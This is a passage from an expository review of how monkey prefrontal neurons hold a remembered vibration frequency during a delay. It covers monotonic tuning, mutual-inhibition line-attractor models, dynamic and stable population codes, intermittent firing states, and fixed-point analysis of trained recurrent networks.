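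Plus neurons fire faster during the delay the higher the first frequency was, and minus neurons fire more slowly. The two kinds are about equally common and lie intermingled in the same hemisphere. Brody and colleagues looked closely at 126 neurons whose rates depended on $f_1$ in every second of a three-second delay. A straight line gave the best description of 54 of them, with a median slope of 0.32 spikes per second for each hertz. For the other 72 they used an S-shaped curve:

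$$r(f_1) = a\tanh\left[\beta(f_1-\theta)\right] + c$$

The midpoint $\theta$ had a median of 23 Hz, near the middle of the range, and the steepness $\beta$ had a median of 0.15 per hertz. A curve with that steepness rises gradually and is nearly straight over about 13 Hz.

A single neuron's signal is too weak to explain the monkey's accuracy, which must come from many neurons together. In a typical neuron whose firing rate changes linearly with vibration frequency, a 4 Hz change alters the rate by 1.3 spikes per second. The neuron fires about 16 spikes per second on average, and if its spikes come at random, the count in one second varies by about 4 from trial to trial.

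Other codes fit the data less well. Few neurons, if any, seemed to prefer a middle frequency the way neurons in the eye-movement task prefer a location. The rates of such neurons would depend on $f_1$ without rising or falling steadily, but only 3.5 per cent of the recordings without monotonic tuning showed any dependence on $f_1$, about what chance would give. There was also little evidence that the population encoded $f_1$ by how many neurons had switched on, as in the chain of stable states that Koulakov and colleagues proposed. That code requires neurons whose rates change in a steep step, each at a different frequency, but Brody and colleagues counted only 22 neurons with a $\beta$ above 0.25, the lowest value at which they thought a threshold made sense. The activity of these neurons was no more closely related to the monkey's choices than that of the rest.

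To measure this relation, Brody and colleagues compared trials with identical stimuli but different answers. They calculated the choice probability, which for a plus neuron is the chance that it fired more on a random trial in which the monkey answered "$f_1$ was higher" than on a random trial with the other answer. A value of 0.5 means no relation. In neurons that carried $f_1$ throughout the delay, the choice probability was above 0.5 and grew as the delay went on, so when a plus neuron fired more than usual for a 22 Hz vibration, the monkey tended to answer as if it had been faster. Lapses of attention would not explain this, because they would push the choice probability in opposite directions depending on which answer was correct, and the two groups of trials did not differ this way.

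A diffusing memory would produce this growth during the delay, because the firing rate just before $f_2$ more closely reflects the memory the monkey will use than the rate two seconds earlier does. But a relation between firing and choice does not prove that these neurons sustain the memory, since they could be receiving it from elsewhere.

### The secondary somatosensory cortex during the delay

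The secondary somatosensory cortex (S2) is a touch area that sends signals to the frontal lobe. *The cortical energy needed for conscious perception* reports that 40 per cent of flutter-responsive S2 neurons have firing rates that depend on frequency. Of these, 57 per cent fire faster as the frequency rises and 43 per cent fire more slowly, so plus and minus neurons exist before the signal reaches the prefrontal cortex.

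Some S2 neurons encode $f_1$ briefly after the delay begins, but for most of the delay their firing rates are low and unrelated to $f_1$. Brody and colleagues report no S2 neurons that encode $f_1$ throughout the delay, and no memory signal at all in the primary somatosensory cortex. Some neurons in the medial premotor cortex do encode $f_1$ throughout the delay, but such neurons are easier to find in the prefrontal cortex.

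S2 neurons at first respond to the second vibration, $f_2$, just as they did to $f_1$. Romo, Hernández and colleagues (2002) found in *Neuronal correlates of decision-making in secondary somatosensory cortex* that the responses of some neurons then come to depend on both frequencies. A few hundred milliseconds after $f_2$ begins, the firing of these neurons also correlates with the monkey's decision. According to *Spatial and temporal influences on discrimination of vibrotactile stimuli on the arm*, about a fifth of the recorded S2 neurons came to signal the difference $f_2-f_1$. S2 had stopped signaling $f_1$ early in the delay, so the remembered value probably came back from another area.

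### A spiking network with two halves

In *A Recurrent Network Model of Somatosensory Parametric Working Memory*, Miller, Brody and colleagues (2003) built a network of 12,000 spiking neurons to reproduce the prefrontal recordings. One half receives input from the plus neurons of S2 and the other from the minus neurons. Each half contains 12 groups, each with 400 excitatory and 100 inhibitory neurons. The halves inhibit each other, and the groups within each half excite one another.

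The groups differ in how easily they become active. Miller and colleagues thought it unlikely that whole columns of prefrontal cortex differ much in their intrinsic excitability, so in their model the differences come from the connections. Groups with high thresholds send stronger excitation to groups with low thresholds than they get back. This works because the neurons fire a few spikes a second even at rest, as real prefrontal neurons do. If a group were silent at rest, its connections could not make another group more excitable.

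A single group with strong self-excitation is a switch. Its steady rates are the solutions of

$$r = F(Wr + I)$$

where $F$ is an S-shaped response function, $W$ is the strength of the self-excitation and $I$ is the input from outside the group. When $W$ is small, there is one solution. When $W$ is large, there is a range of $I$ with two stable rates, one low and one high, and an unstable one between them. At the borderline value of $W$, this range shrinks to a single value of $I$, called a cusp. There the curve $F(Wr+I)$ touches the line $r$ at its steepest point with a slope of exactly 1, and moves away from it only as the cube of the distance. Rates close to that point therefore drift very slowly.

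For one group, this nearly continuous range covers only a few spikes per second. Miller and colleagues widened it by letting the groups recruit one another, so that each newly active group adds excitation to those already firing and raises their rates slightly. This works only if the network is fine-tuned so that the cusps of all the groups line up at the same level of input. Even then, the network has a finite number of stable states, close to the number of groups, with small steps in firing rate between them.

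Errors affecting whole groups do the most damage. With random errors of 5 per cent in the connections of each group, the rates drifted towards a few stable levels over two to three seconds, and after six seconds the network could distinguish no more than three or four stimuli. The network still worked well with errors of 10 per cent in the connections of individual neurons, provided the errors between groups stayed around 1 per cent. Individual errors of 10 per cent average out to 0.5 per cent across 400 neurons. Miller and colleagues suggest that neurons could keep the network tuned by regulating their own long-term firing rates. Average rates between about 8 and 15 spikes per second occur only very close to the correct input level, so even coarse control of the rate would set that level precisely.

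The network also adds up its input over several seconds, so a longer vibration of the same frequency would leave a different memory, at least for inputs of moderate strength. The monkeys' task could not reveal this effect because the first vibration always lasted half a second.

### Memory and decision on one axis

Miller and colleagues' network holds $f_1$ but does not compare it with $f_2$. In the recordings, the same prefrontal neurons do both. During the delay, their firing rates are graded with $f_1$. Soon after $f_2$ begins, the rates split into two groups according to the button the monkey will press. Plus neurons usually fire most when the monkey will answer that $f_1$ was higher.

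Machens, Romo and Brody (2005), in *Flexible Control of Mutual Inhibition*, proposed that the memory and the decision are positions on a single axis. They pictured the position as a marble on an energy landscape that changes shape twice during a trial. The first vibration creates a valley at a position that depends on $f_1$, and the marble settles there. During the delay the landscape is flat, so the marble stays where it is. The second vibration raises a peak at the position of $f_2$. The marble then rolls down the low-frequency side if $f_1$ was lower than $f_2$, and down the other side if it was higher.

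Their circuit has only two nodes, a population of plus neurons and a population of minus neurons that inhibit each other. Both receive the same excitatory input $E$. A linear approximation shows how they can hold a memory. Let $p$ and $q$ be the rates of the plus and minus nodes, $I_+$ and $I_-$ their total inputs from outside, and $g$ the strength of the inhibition multiplied by the slope of each node's response:

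$$\tau\frac{dp}{dt} = -p - gq + I_+, \qquad \tau\frac{dq}{dt} = -q - gp + I_-$$

Subtracting and adding these equations gives

$$\tau\frac{d(p-q)}{dt} = -(1-g)(p-q) + I_+ - I_-$$

$$\tau\frac{d(p+q)}{dt} = -(1+g)(p+q) + I_+ + I_-$$

The sum of the rates settles faster than a single unit would on its own. Their difference behaves like the self-exciting unit of the earlier theory, with $g$ in place of $w$. If the plus node fires more, it suppresses the minus node, which then inhibits the plus node less. So two inhibitory connections in a loop act like excitation, and at $g = 1$ they cancel the leak exactly.

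With constant inputs, the difference has a fixed point at

$$p-q = \frac{I_+-I_-}{1-g}$$

The fixed point is stable if $g$ is below 1 and unstable if $g$ is above 1. The nodes in the full model have S-shaped responses, so $g$ depends on where on the curve they operate. Changing the inputs can therefore make a stable fixed point unstable without changing the connections. Machens and colleagues also ran a version with 250 noisy spiking neurons in each node, and it behaved almost identically.

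In the recordings, a high first frequency excites plus neurons but a high second frequency inhibits them, although the S2 neurons respond to both in the same way. The sign of $1-g$ explains this reversal, which is also necessary in the model. For the fixed point to move up with the stimulus frequency, $I_+-I_-$ has to increase with frequency when $g$ is below 1 and decrease with it when $g$ is above 1. Machens and colleagues added a small switching circuit that passes S2 plus signals to the frontal plus neurons while $E$ is high and S2 minus signals while $E$ is low. They presented it as one possible arrangement. *Context-dependent modulation of functional connectivity* also addresses how prefrontal neurons can respond to S2 signals differently for the two stimuli.

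### A trial with 22 Hz and 26 Hz

Suppose the first vibration is 22 Hz, in the middle of the range. During loading, the S2 plus and minus neurons drive the two nodes equally, so the valley lies at $p = q$, and the rates move there quickly from any starting values. With 34 Hz, the valley would lie where the plus node fires more, and with 10 Hz, where the minus node fires more.

When the vibration stops, the input from S2 disappears and only $E$ remains. Machens and colleagues chose the value of $E$ so that the response curves of the two nodes, drawn on the same axes, largely overlap. Each point where the curves meet is a fixed point, so the overlap gives a nearly continuous line of fixed points. The state stays at the position for 22 Hz, apart from random drift along the line.

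At the second vibration, a control signal lowers $E$, and the response curves now cross at one unstable point with a stable point on either side. A second vibration of 26 Hz puts the unstable point at the position for 26 Hz, so the memory starts 4 Hz below it. If $y$ is the distance from the unstable point in hertz, then near that point

$$y(t) = -4\,e^{(g-1)t/\tau}$$

With a $\tau$ of 100 milliseconds and a $g$ of 1.5, for example, the distance doubles every 139 milliseconds. It grows until the minus node is firing strongly and the plus node has almost stopped. In this "no" state, the monkey correctly answers that the first vibration was not faster. If the second vibration had been 18 Hz, the memory would have started 4 Hz above the unstable point, and the plus node would have ended up firing strongly instead.

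Noise can reverse the outcome. If the memory drifted up to 27 Hz during the delay, it would be above 26 Hz and the monkey would wrongly answer "yes". If the drift had a standard deviation of 3 Hz by the end of the delay, the memory would end the delay above 26 Hz on about 9 per cent of trials, but above 30 Hz on only 0.4 per cent. On the error trials, plus neurons would already have been firing faster than usual before the second vibration, as the choice probabilities show for real neurons.

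### Predictions of the mutual-inhibition model

Correlations between pairs of neurons provide some support for the circuit. Machens and colleagues measured how the firing rates of two neurons varied together across trials with the same $f_1$. In the recordings, the average correlation was 0.13 between two plus neurons, 0.08 between two minus neurons and −0.08 between a plus and a minus neuron. The corresponding values in the spiking model were 0.08, 0.12 and −0.11. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Machens and colleagues got the idea of mutual inhibition from the recorded correlations. Any noise that moves the population along a line would also produce correlations with these signs.

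Two other predictions depend less on the data that shaped the model. The first is for trials in which the two frequencies are equal, so that "yes" and "no" are equally likely. When both are 30 Hz, the state starts closer to the "yes" end of the axis, so "yes" answers should be faster than "no" answers, and when both are 12 Hz, "no" answers should be faster. This prediction applies to any circuit that produces the single axis, as long as the monkey responds when the state reaches either end and the time this takes depends mostly on the distance.

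The other prediction is that drugs that strengthen inhibition, such as benzodiazepines, should push $g$ above 1 during the delay and create a peak at about 22 Hz before the second vibration arrives. If $g$ were 1.1 and $\tau$ were 100 milliseconds, a memory 0.5 Hz above the peak would move to 10 Hz above it in three seconds. The monkey would tend to remember only whether the first vibration had been high or low. Machens and colleagues tested neither prediction in 2005, and direct tests are hard to find in later work.

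### One dimension, and what it leaves out

In this model, the memory has an intrinsic dimension of 1 because one number, the difference between the two nodes' activity, specifies it. The network also has one slow direction, because it quickly corrects any change in the sum. Including minus neurons as well as plus neurons doesn't add a dimension, because the minus neurons' rates fall as the plus neurons' rates rise, so the population's activity still moves along one line in state space.

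The embedding dimension would also be close to 1 if all the neurons had typical tuning. In a model population, 54 neurons have the median straight-line slope and 72 have the median S-shaped curve, which is centred on 22 Hz and changes by 10 spikes per second over the range. For seven equally likely frequencies from 10 to 34 Hz, the first principal component explains 99.4 per cent of the variance, and the participation ratio is 1.01, compared with 6.4 for the ring with 20-degree Gaussian tuning. Real neurons differ in their midpoints and steepness, which bends the line somewhat more.

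These figures describe rates averaged over the delay, but in 90 per cent of the neurons that carried $f_1$ throughout, the firing rate changed systematically over time. A stationary point on a line does not explain this change. The flat landscape also needs fine-tuning, since the two response curves must overlap closely. Machens and colleagues followed Koulakov and colleagues in building a more robust version from units with two stable states. Two variables still described this version approximately. Neither version explains where the signal that lowers $E$ comes from, or how the brain knows that the next vibration is the one to compare.

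The recordings also don't prove that the stored values form a continuum. As in the eye-movement task, the experiments used too few stimuli to rule out a set of separate patterns, and Miller and colleagues add that animals tend to sort values into categories when they can. Smooth tuning in single neurons is evidence against large jumps between stored values, but not against small ones.

The memory might also depend partly on changes in synapses, as well as on persistent firing. Deco, Rolls and Romo (2010), in *Synaptic dynamics and decision making*, use synaptic facilitation, a temporary strengthening of synapses after recent activity, to carry $f_1$ through the delay. The trace lasts into the second vibration, so neurons can respond to a combination of the two frequencies, as some in the ventral premotor cortex do. If synapses do store part of the value, a count of dimensions in the firing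 rates would miss that part.

### Other magnitudes and human recordings

Brody and colleagues expected monotonic codes wherever the remembered values have a natural order and a limited range. Eye position has both, and goldfish neurons encode it monotonically. Locations around a circle have no lowest or highest value, so neurons with preferred locations make more sense there. The number of items in a display also has a natural order, but Nieder and colleagues found prefrontal neurons that each preferred a particular number. Brody and colleagues suggest that the task may explain the difference, since numbers come in separate steps and are more abstract than a vibration.

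*Magnitude Codes for Cross-Modal Working Memory in the Primate Frontal Association Cortex* goes beyond touch and cites delay activity for remembered sights and sounds. *Linking Perception, Cognition, and Action* describes a model that also uses mutual inhibition, with two populations of neurons storing and judging time intervals.

In people performing the vibration task, electroencephalography (EEG) has shown that the power of beta oscillations (15 to 35 Hz) increases with the remembered frequency. *Gamma and Beta Oscillations in Human MEG* reports that the source was consistently in the right inferior frontal gyrus, part of the prefrontal cortex, and adds evidence from magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields. The human signal is monotonic too, but it combines the activity of very many cells. If people have equal numbers of plus and minus neurons, the changes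 in the two groups' firing rates would largely cancel, so the rise in beta power is probably not a direct measure of either group.

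## Delay activity that changes over time, 2003 to 2025

Most prefrontal neurons recorded in the vibration task change their firing rate during the delay, whereas a line attractor produces steady firing. Brody and colleagues averaged each neuron's firing over all the first frequencies, compared the three successive seconds of the delay, and found a significant change in 560 of 777 neurons. The rate rose throughout the delay in 42 per cent of these, fell throughout in 31 per cent, fell and then rose in 21 per cent, and rose and then fell in 6 per cent. The choice of neurons does not explain the result, because the 777 included 217 units from electrodes that the experimenters had judged irrelevant to the task, and 112 of those also changed.

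Some of the change could come from the start of the delay, when the memory is still forming, or from the end, when the monkey is getting ready for the second vibration. Brody and colleagues therefore repeated the test without the first and last half-seconds of the delay. Among the 126 neurons that carried the frequency throughout the delay, 67 per cent still changed. The same firing rate in such a neuron can correspond to different frequencies at different times, so decoding the frequency from that neuron alone requires knowing how much time has passed.

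### Early, persistent and late neurons

Tuning to the frequency also changes during the delay. Brody and colleagues called a neuron early if its firing rate depended on the first frequency in the first second of a three-second delay but not in the last, late if the reverse was true, and persistent if its rate depended on the frequency in all three seconds. Of 534 neurons, 31 per cent were early, 33 per cent late and 24 per cent persistent, and the rest fitted no group. Late tuning does not seem to be preparation for the movement, because the fifth monkey, which had to delay its response, had an even larger share of late neurons.

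The grouping depends on a significance test, so a neuron whose tuning weakened but did not disappear could be classed as early. The monkeys' choices give the grouping some independent support, because the choice probability of early neurons was clearly above 0.5 only at the beginning of the delay, and that of late neurons only towards the end.

The timing of delay activity depends on how long the monkey expects to wait. Brody and colleagues recorded 51 neurons first in a block of trials with three-second delays and then in a block with six-second delays. In the seven late neurons they examined closely, the response mostly stretched to about twice its length instead of shifting later. Most late neurons whose adjustment was visible from trial to trial needed only one or two trials to adjust. The monkeys were right on 79 per cent of the first trials of the six-second blocks and on 93 per cent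 of later ones. The unexpected delay may have disturbed the memory, though it could also have simply surprised the monkeys.

Drover (2014) argues in *Timing over Tuning* that these findings count against a line attractor made of fixed points. The number of neurons carrying the frequency falls until about the middle of the delay and then rises. Drover's model reproduces this with a wave of activity that travels along a chain of neurons. Early neurons lose their tuning as the back of the wave passes them, and late neurons gain theirs as the front arrives. A signal from outside the chain lets the late neurons respond about halfway through the delay, and it boosts the activity to make up for badly tuned connections. This eases the fine-tuning problem, but the signal has to arrive at the right time. A longer delay requires only a later signal.

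Other classifications of the neurons did not reveal a simpler circuit. *Heterogenous Population Coding of a Short-Term Memory and Decision Task* (Jun, Miller and colleagues, 2010) used linear regression to describe how each prefrontal neuron responded to the two frequencies and the decision over a trial. Individual neurons responded reliably, but each had its own combination of properties. The categories of neurons differed little in how much information they carried or how closely they followed the monkey's behaviour. Jun and colleagues also looked for the cell types that two circuit models predicted, but did not find significant numbers of them.

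### Separating frequency from time

In *Functional, But Not Anatomical, Separation of "What" and "When" in Prefrontal Cortex*, Machens, Romo and Brody (2010) asked whether a few simple signals could explain this variety. They looked for axes in state space along which activity varied with either the remembered frequency or time, but as little as possible with both. A few such components captured 95 per cent of the variance in the firing rates of more than 800 neurons. The components related to memory accounted for less than 20 per cent. Each neuron appeared to combine the components at random, so the same cells carried information about both frequency and time.

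Machens and colleagues built a linear model in which separate mechanisms maintain time and memory within one population of neurons. In this model, a line attractor could still hold the frequency but would explain only a small part of the neurons' activity.

Kobak and colleagues (2016), in *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data*, extended the approach to the whole trial, including the decision. They separated the activity of 832 neurons from two monkeys into components for time alone, for the first frequency, for the decision and for the interaction between frequency and decision. They tested when each quantity could be decoded from single pseudotrials, which combine the activity of neurons recorded at different times and so do not show how the whole population varied together on any real trial.

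In *Neuronal Population Coding of Parametric Working Memory*, Barak, Tsodyks and Romo (2010) tracked how a population's neurons were tuned to the first frequency throughout the trial. The representation weakened after the vibration ended and then emerged in a different form towards the end of the delay. They suggested that facilitated synapses between the neurons might hold the frequency in the meantime. Their result does not rule out a separate, steady memory signal, because a population can preserve one while its tuning changes.

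### Cross-temporal decoding

Many researchers measure the stability of a code by training a decoder at one time and testing it at another. They divide each trial into short windows and calculate every neuron's firing rate in each window. They train a classifier on some of the trials to identify the remembered value from the firing rates in one window. Then, keeping its weights fixed, they test it on the remaining trials in every window. Repeating this for each training window produces a square grid of accuracies, with training time on one axis and testing time on the other.

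On the diagonal of the grid, the decoder is trained and tested on activity from the same time. If accuracy is high along the diagonal but falls to chance away from it, the population has a dynamic code, meaning it carries the value throughout but keeps changing the pattern that encodes it. A large square of high accuracy means one set of decoder weights works throughout the period it covers. Many results lie between these two cases. Mendoza-Halliday (2017), in *Neuronal population coding of perceived and memorized visual features*, decoded remembered directions of motion in 40-millisecond windows and found that accuracy away from the diagonal was above chance but often lower than on it.

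How quickly the pattern of activity changes depends heavily on the part of the trial. Stokes and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic Coding for Cognitive Control in Prefrontal Cortex*, found that the pattern changed quickly while monkeys processed a cue and became more stable in the delay. Classifiers trained on activity during the cue did not work in the delay. Spaak and colleagues (2017), in *Stable and Dynamic Coding for Working Memory in Primate Prefrontal Cortex*, found a similar sequence in monkeys remembering locations, and classifiers generalised robustly across time late in the delay. They concluded that the patterns changed because different neurons carried the location at different times and some neurons changed which locations they preferred. The relations between the patterns for different locations stayed much the same.

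Some of the disagreement may arise because electrodes pick up different neurons in different studies. In Cavanagh, Towers and colleagues (2018), *Reconciling persistent and dynamic hypotheses of working memory coding in prefrontal cortex*, memory signals were strongest in ventrolateral prefrontal neurons with long intrinsic time constants, whose activity fluctuates slowly. The review *A Diversity of Intrinsic Timescales Underlie Neural Computations* describes two studies that split lateral prefrontal neurons by this measure and found a stable code in the slow group and a dynamic code in the fast group.

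### A fixed readout from changing neurons

A dynamic code seems to require areas receiving these signals to track how every neuron's tuning changes during the trial, as *Persistent Activity During Working Memory From Front to Back* (2021) explains. They can avoid this if some weighted sum of the firing rates depends on the remembered value in the same way throughout.

Suppose neuron A encodes the frequency $f_1$ early in the delay and neuron B encodes it late. At first, A fires at $14 + 0.4(f_1-22)$ spikes per second and B fires at 6 regardless of $f_1$. In the middle of the delay, both fire at $10 + 0.2(f_1-22)$. By the end, A fires at 6 and B fires at $14 + 0.4(f_1-22)$. The table gives their rates for two frequencies.

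| Part of the delay | First frequency | Neuron A | Neuron B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 14 Hz | 10.8 | 6.0 | 16.8 |
| Early | 30 Hz | 17.2 | 6.0 | 23.2 |
| Middle | 14 Hz | 8.4 | 8.4 | 16.8 |
| Middle | 30 Hz | 11.6 | 11.6 | 23.2 |
| Late | 14 Hz | 6.0 | 10.8 | 16.8 |
| Late | 30 Hz | 6.0 | 17.2 | 23.2 |

The sum does not change with time, so one formula always recovers the frequency:

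$$\hat f_1 = 22 + \frac{r_A + r_B - 20}{0.4}$$

A decoder trained only on the early activity would use A and ignore B, because B carries no information at that time. It would fail late in the delay, giving 2 Hz for every vibration. Poor cross-temporal decoding therefore shows only that the weights that work best at one moment work badly at another, and a fixed readout could still work throughout the delay.

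The fixed readout is less accurate than A alone early in the delay, when B contributes only noise. If both neurons have independent noise of the same size, adding them makes the typical error in that period about 41 per cent larger.

For a larger population, write the firing rates as

$$\mathbf r(t,f_1) = \mathbf m(t) + (f_1-22)\,\mathbf d(t)$$

Here $\mathbf m(t)$ lists the neurons' average rates and $\mathbf d(t)$ lists the slopes of their tuning. A set of weights $\mathbf w$ gives a fixed readout if $\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf m(t)$ and $\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf d(t)$ both stay constant and $\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf d(t)$ is not zero. In the example, $\mathbf w$ is (1, 1), and $\mathbf d$ changes from (0.4, 0) to (0, 0.4). If every neuron's slope changed sign but kept its size, no fixed linear readout could work.

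In *Stable population coding for working memory coexists with heterogeneous neural dynamics*, Murray and colleagues (2017) looked for such a readout in recordings of hundreds of prefrontal neurons from the vibration and eye-movement tasks. They averaged activity over the delay and applied PCA to the differences between stimuli. The resulting axes define a stable subspace, a small set of directions in state space along which the remembered values keep nearly the same positions. Decoding from this subspace generalised better across time than decoding from subspaces fitted to single moments. Three earlier circuit models did not reproduce the main features of the population activity, but a linear network with suitable connections did.

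A stable code is harder to find when a distractor appears during the delay. Parthasarathy, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Time-invariant working memory representations in the presence of code-morphing*, studied prefrontal activity in which a distractor changed the code but the memory survived. They used an optimisation algorithm to find a low-dimensional subspace that still held the memory in a constant form. With hundreds of neurons and only a few stimuli, some direction will often look constant in the data used to find it, so such results need to be tested on new trials. Averaging over the delay, as Murray and colleagues did, is less open to this problem because it does not search for stability directly. Neither analysis shows that another brain area uses the readout.

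A fixed readout also does not mean that the network has only one slow direction. Suppose that A gradually passes its activity to B, with a time constant $T$. Ignoring constant inputs, the linear rate equation gives this behaviour if A excites itself with weight $1-\tau/T$, B excites itself with weight 1 and A excites B with weight $\tau/T$:

$$\frac{dr_A}{dt} = -\frac{r_A}{T}, \qquad \frac{dr_B}{dt} = \frac{r_A}{T}, \qquad \frac{d(r_A+r_B)}{dt} = 0$$

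A nudge to B alone never fades, and a nudge that raises A and lowers B by the same amount fades only slowly, with time constant $T$. The network thus has two slow directions, though it remembers only one number. B's weight still has to be exactly 1, so a changing code does not remove the fine-tuning problem.

An external timing signal could replace part of this mechanism, but in a linear network a signal that is the same on every trial changes only the average rates $\mathbf m(t)$. It can change the tuning as well only if the network has a nonlinearity, such as a threshold. A neuron below threshold shows no tuning, but a rising input could lift it into the range where it does.

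### Slow trajectories in four experiments

If activity changes during the delay, it could also keep track of time. Cueva, Marcos and colleagues tested this in *Delay activity dynamics* (2018 preprint, later published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*), using recordings from four monkey experiments. The first was the vibration task. In the second, monkeys saw a picture and waited 1.5 seconds to find out whether they would get a drink. In the third, they reproduced a time interval, and in the fourth, they compared how long two pictures had lasted.

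Cueva and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish activity at two moments, using 100-millisecond windows. If activity has reached a fixed point, it differs between the two moments only by noise, and the classifier performs at chance. In the task with the uncertain drink, the classifier was nearly perfect for about half a second after the picture disappeared, then fell close to chance for the rest of the delay. It could still decode the expected reward, so noise was not hiding all the information in the activity.

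Slowly changing activity can look like a fixed point when the delay is short. In the vibration task, with delays of three or six seconds, the classifier could distinguish moments more than a second apart but not neighbouring ones. Time was easier to decode in the two tasks that required the monkeys to measure it. When Cueva and colleagues subtracted the linear trend from each neuron's firing rate, time decoding dropped close to chance in all three experiments where it had worked.

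Cueva and colleagues also measured cumulative dimensionality, the number of dimensions that a trajectory has explored up to each moment of the delay. It rose quickly for about half a second and then slowly or not at all. If every neuron's firing rate changes linearly with time, the population moves along a straight line in state space and adds only one dimension. For comparison, they used a simulated reservoir network, which has random connections and can produce a new pattern at every moment. Its dimensionality kept growing in proportion to time, and a decoder trained at a few moments was near chance at others. In the recordings, such decoders generalised well to other moments, although less well for vibration frequency than for expected reward.

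Cumulative dimensionality measures how many dimensions activity spans over time for one stimulus, whereas the embedding dimension of a memory manifold measures how many it spans across stimuli, often after averaging over time. Cueva and colleagues point out that activity can have many dimensions across stimuli and still follow a simple path for each one. Activity in the vibration task depends on both time and frequency, so its intrinsic dimension during the delay is 2 instead of 1.

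The slow changes may have more to do with expecting the next event than with remembering the last one. Cueva and colleagues trained an RNN on the vibration task, and it stored the frequency at fixed points. Its activity changed slowly, as in the monkeys, only when it also had to predict when the second vibration would arrive. Spaak and colleagues' recordings are consistent with this. Average prefrontal firing stayed high until the eye movement when the delay was fixed, but returned to baseline soon after the cue when the delay was unpredictable.

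### Firing within single trials

Averaging over trials can also hide pauses in activity, because the average looks continuous if the pauses come at different times in each trial. Panichello, Jonikaitis and colleagues (*Intermittent rate coding and cue-specific ensembles support working memory*, 2024) looked for such pauses with Neuropixels probes, thin silicon shafts that record from hundreds of neurons at once. Three monkeys remembered one of eight locations for about a second and a half. A typical session yielded 329 units, each a single neuron or a small group of neurons.

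For each moment of each trial, a classifier estimated the probability that the cue had been at its true location rather than the opposite one. This probability repeatedly fell to chance and recovered within a single delay. In 19 of 25 sessions, a two-state model described it better than a one-state model. On states, in which the location could be decoded, lasted 192 milliseconds on average, and Off states lasted 146 milliseconds. To check that the states were not artefacts of the classifier, Panichello and colleagues defined them with half of the units and examined the other half. In those units, location explained 8.2 per cent of the variance in firing rate during On states and 0.7 per cent during Off states. Their average firing rate was also back at its pre-cue level during Off states.

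The same code returned after an Off state, whereas a local attractor that depended only on continuous firing would have lost the location. Classifiers trained on the response to the cue also worked across the delay, unlike those of Stokes and colleagues. Panichello and colleagues propose that the cue temporarily strengthens synapses between the neurons it activates, so that any general increase in input can later restart the right pattern. In support, they found pairs of units that tended to fire within 10 milliseconds of each other, and during Off states the set of such pairs depended on the remembered location. This evidence is indirect because they inferred the connections from spikes rather than measuring synapses. The classifier only had to separate locations 180 degrees apart, so it could not measure how precisely the location survived an Off state.

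Mozumder, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Asynchronous firing and off states in working memory maintenance*, agree that the information fluctuates but disagree that firing stops. They recorded 2,297 single neurons in the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys over 13 sessions. In one trial with the cue at the recording site's preferred location, the combined firing of 253 units was above baseline in 57 of 60 time bins. With the cue at a non-preferred location, it was above baseline in only one bin. An experimenter who used a non-preferred location could easily conclude that persistent activity was absent.

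To look for shared silences, they took groups of at least five neurons with the same preferred location and measured the longest gap in which no neuron in the group fired. Faster firing should shorten this gap, but if the whole group sometimes went silent, the gap would depend less on firing rate. They compared the recordings with shuffled data that mixed neurons from different trials. The gap depended on firing rate more strongly in the real recordings than in the shuffled data, the opposite of what shared silences would produce. Neurons with the same preference seemed to take turns firing, which left fewer long gaps than independent firing would.

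Mozumder and colleagues also found Off states, using a classifier like Panichello and colleagues'. Prefrontal tuning was 78 per cent weaker during these states than during On states. In seven further sessions, they recorded from the prefrontal and parietal cortex simultaneously. Parietal tuning weakened by only 30 per cent during prefrontal Off states, and prefrontal tuning weakened by 12 per cent during parietal Off states. The lapses are therefore partly shared, but one area usually still carries the location when the other loses it. Signals between areas could restore the memory without strengthened synapses, although the recordings do not rule out a role for them.

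The lapses may not be specific to memory either. Mozumder and colleagues compared decoding from neurons recorded together with decoding from artificial populations that combined different trials, where fluctuations shared between neurons would average out. Decoding from the real populations was worse in 7 of the 13 sessions and better in one. The loss was about as large during the cue and the eye movement as during the delay.

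## Networks trained to compare two values, 2013 to 2025

Machens, Romo and Brody chose the mechanism in their two-node circuit, which they designed to hold a vibration frequency on a line. Training an RNN leaves the mechanism open, because the modeller specifies the inputs and the desired outputs, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the weights until the network produces those outputs.

For the vibration task, the input can be a pulse whose height represents the first frequency $f_1$, then a gap, then a pulse for $f_2$. The output is a weighted sum of the firing rates, and the error is the squared difference between this sum and the correct answer, summed over many trials. Most modellers reduce the error with backpropagation through time, which runs a trial forwards, then works backwards to calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the error. It then moves every weight a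 small step in the direction that lowers the error, with the learning rate setting the size of the step.

Real synapses probably do not learn this way, because adjusting each weight requires information from the rest of the network and from earlier moments in the trial. *Biologically plausible learning in recurrent neural networks reproduces neural dynamics* uses a learning rule better suited to real synapses, and the trained networks still develop activity that resembles cortical recordings.

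### Searching for fixed points and slow points

A network of 100 units can have 10,000 connections, and a list of their strengths does not reveal how the network remembers. In 2013, Sussillo and Barak, in *Opening the Black Box*, proposed looking for the places in state space where the activity stops or nearly stops. Write the rate equation as $dx/dt = F(x)$, with time measured in units of $\tau$. Running the network forwards finds only stable fixed points, and running it backwards finds only points that are unstable in every direction. Neither finds saddles, which are stable in some directions and unstable in others. Sussillo and Barak instead minimise half the squared speed of the state:

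$$q(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,|F(x)|^2$$

The quantity $q$ is zero at a fixed point and positive everywhere else. The search starts from many states that the network visits during the task and moves in directions that reduce $q$. It does not follow the network's own path, so it can reach a saddle that the network would move away from.

The next step is to linearise the dynamics around each point found. A small disturbance $\delta$ then obeys

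$$\frac{d\delta}{dt} = J\,\delta, \qquad J_{ij} = \frac{\partial F_i}{\partial x_j}$$

A disturbance along an eigenvector of $J$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$ changes as $e^{\lambda t}$. It fades if $\lambda$ is negative, grows if $\lambda$ is positive, and changes slowly if $\lambda$ is close to zero.

One of Sussillo and Barak's examples has only two variables:

$$\frac{dx_1}{dt} = (1-x_1^2)\,x_2, \qquad \frac{dx_2}{dt} = \frac{x_1}{2} - x_2$$

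It has fixed points at $(1, \tfrac12)$, $(-1, -\tfrac12)$ and the origin. The two outer points are stable because both eigenvalues there are −1. The eigenvalues at the origin are 0.37 and −1.37, so it is unstable. A state can approach the origin along one direction, but it then leaves along the other and ends at one of the outer points. The unstable point in Machens and colleagues' circuit separates "yes" from "no" in the same way.

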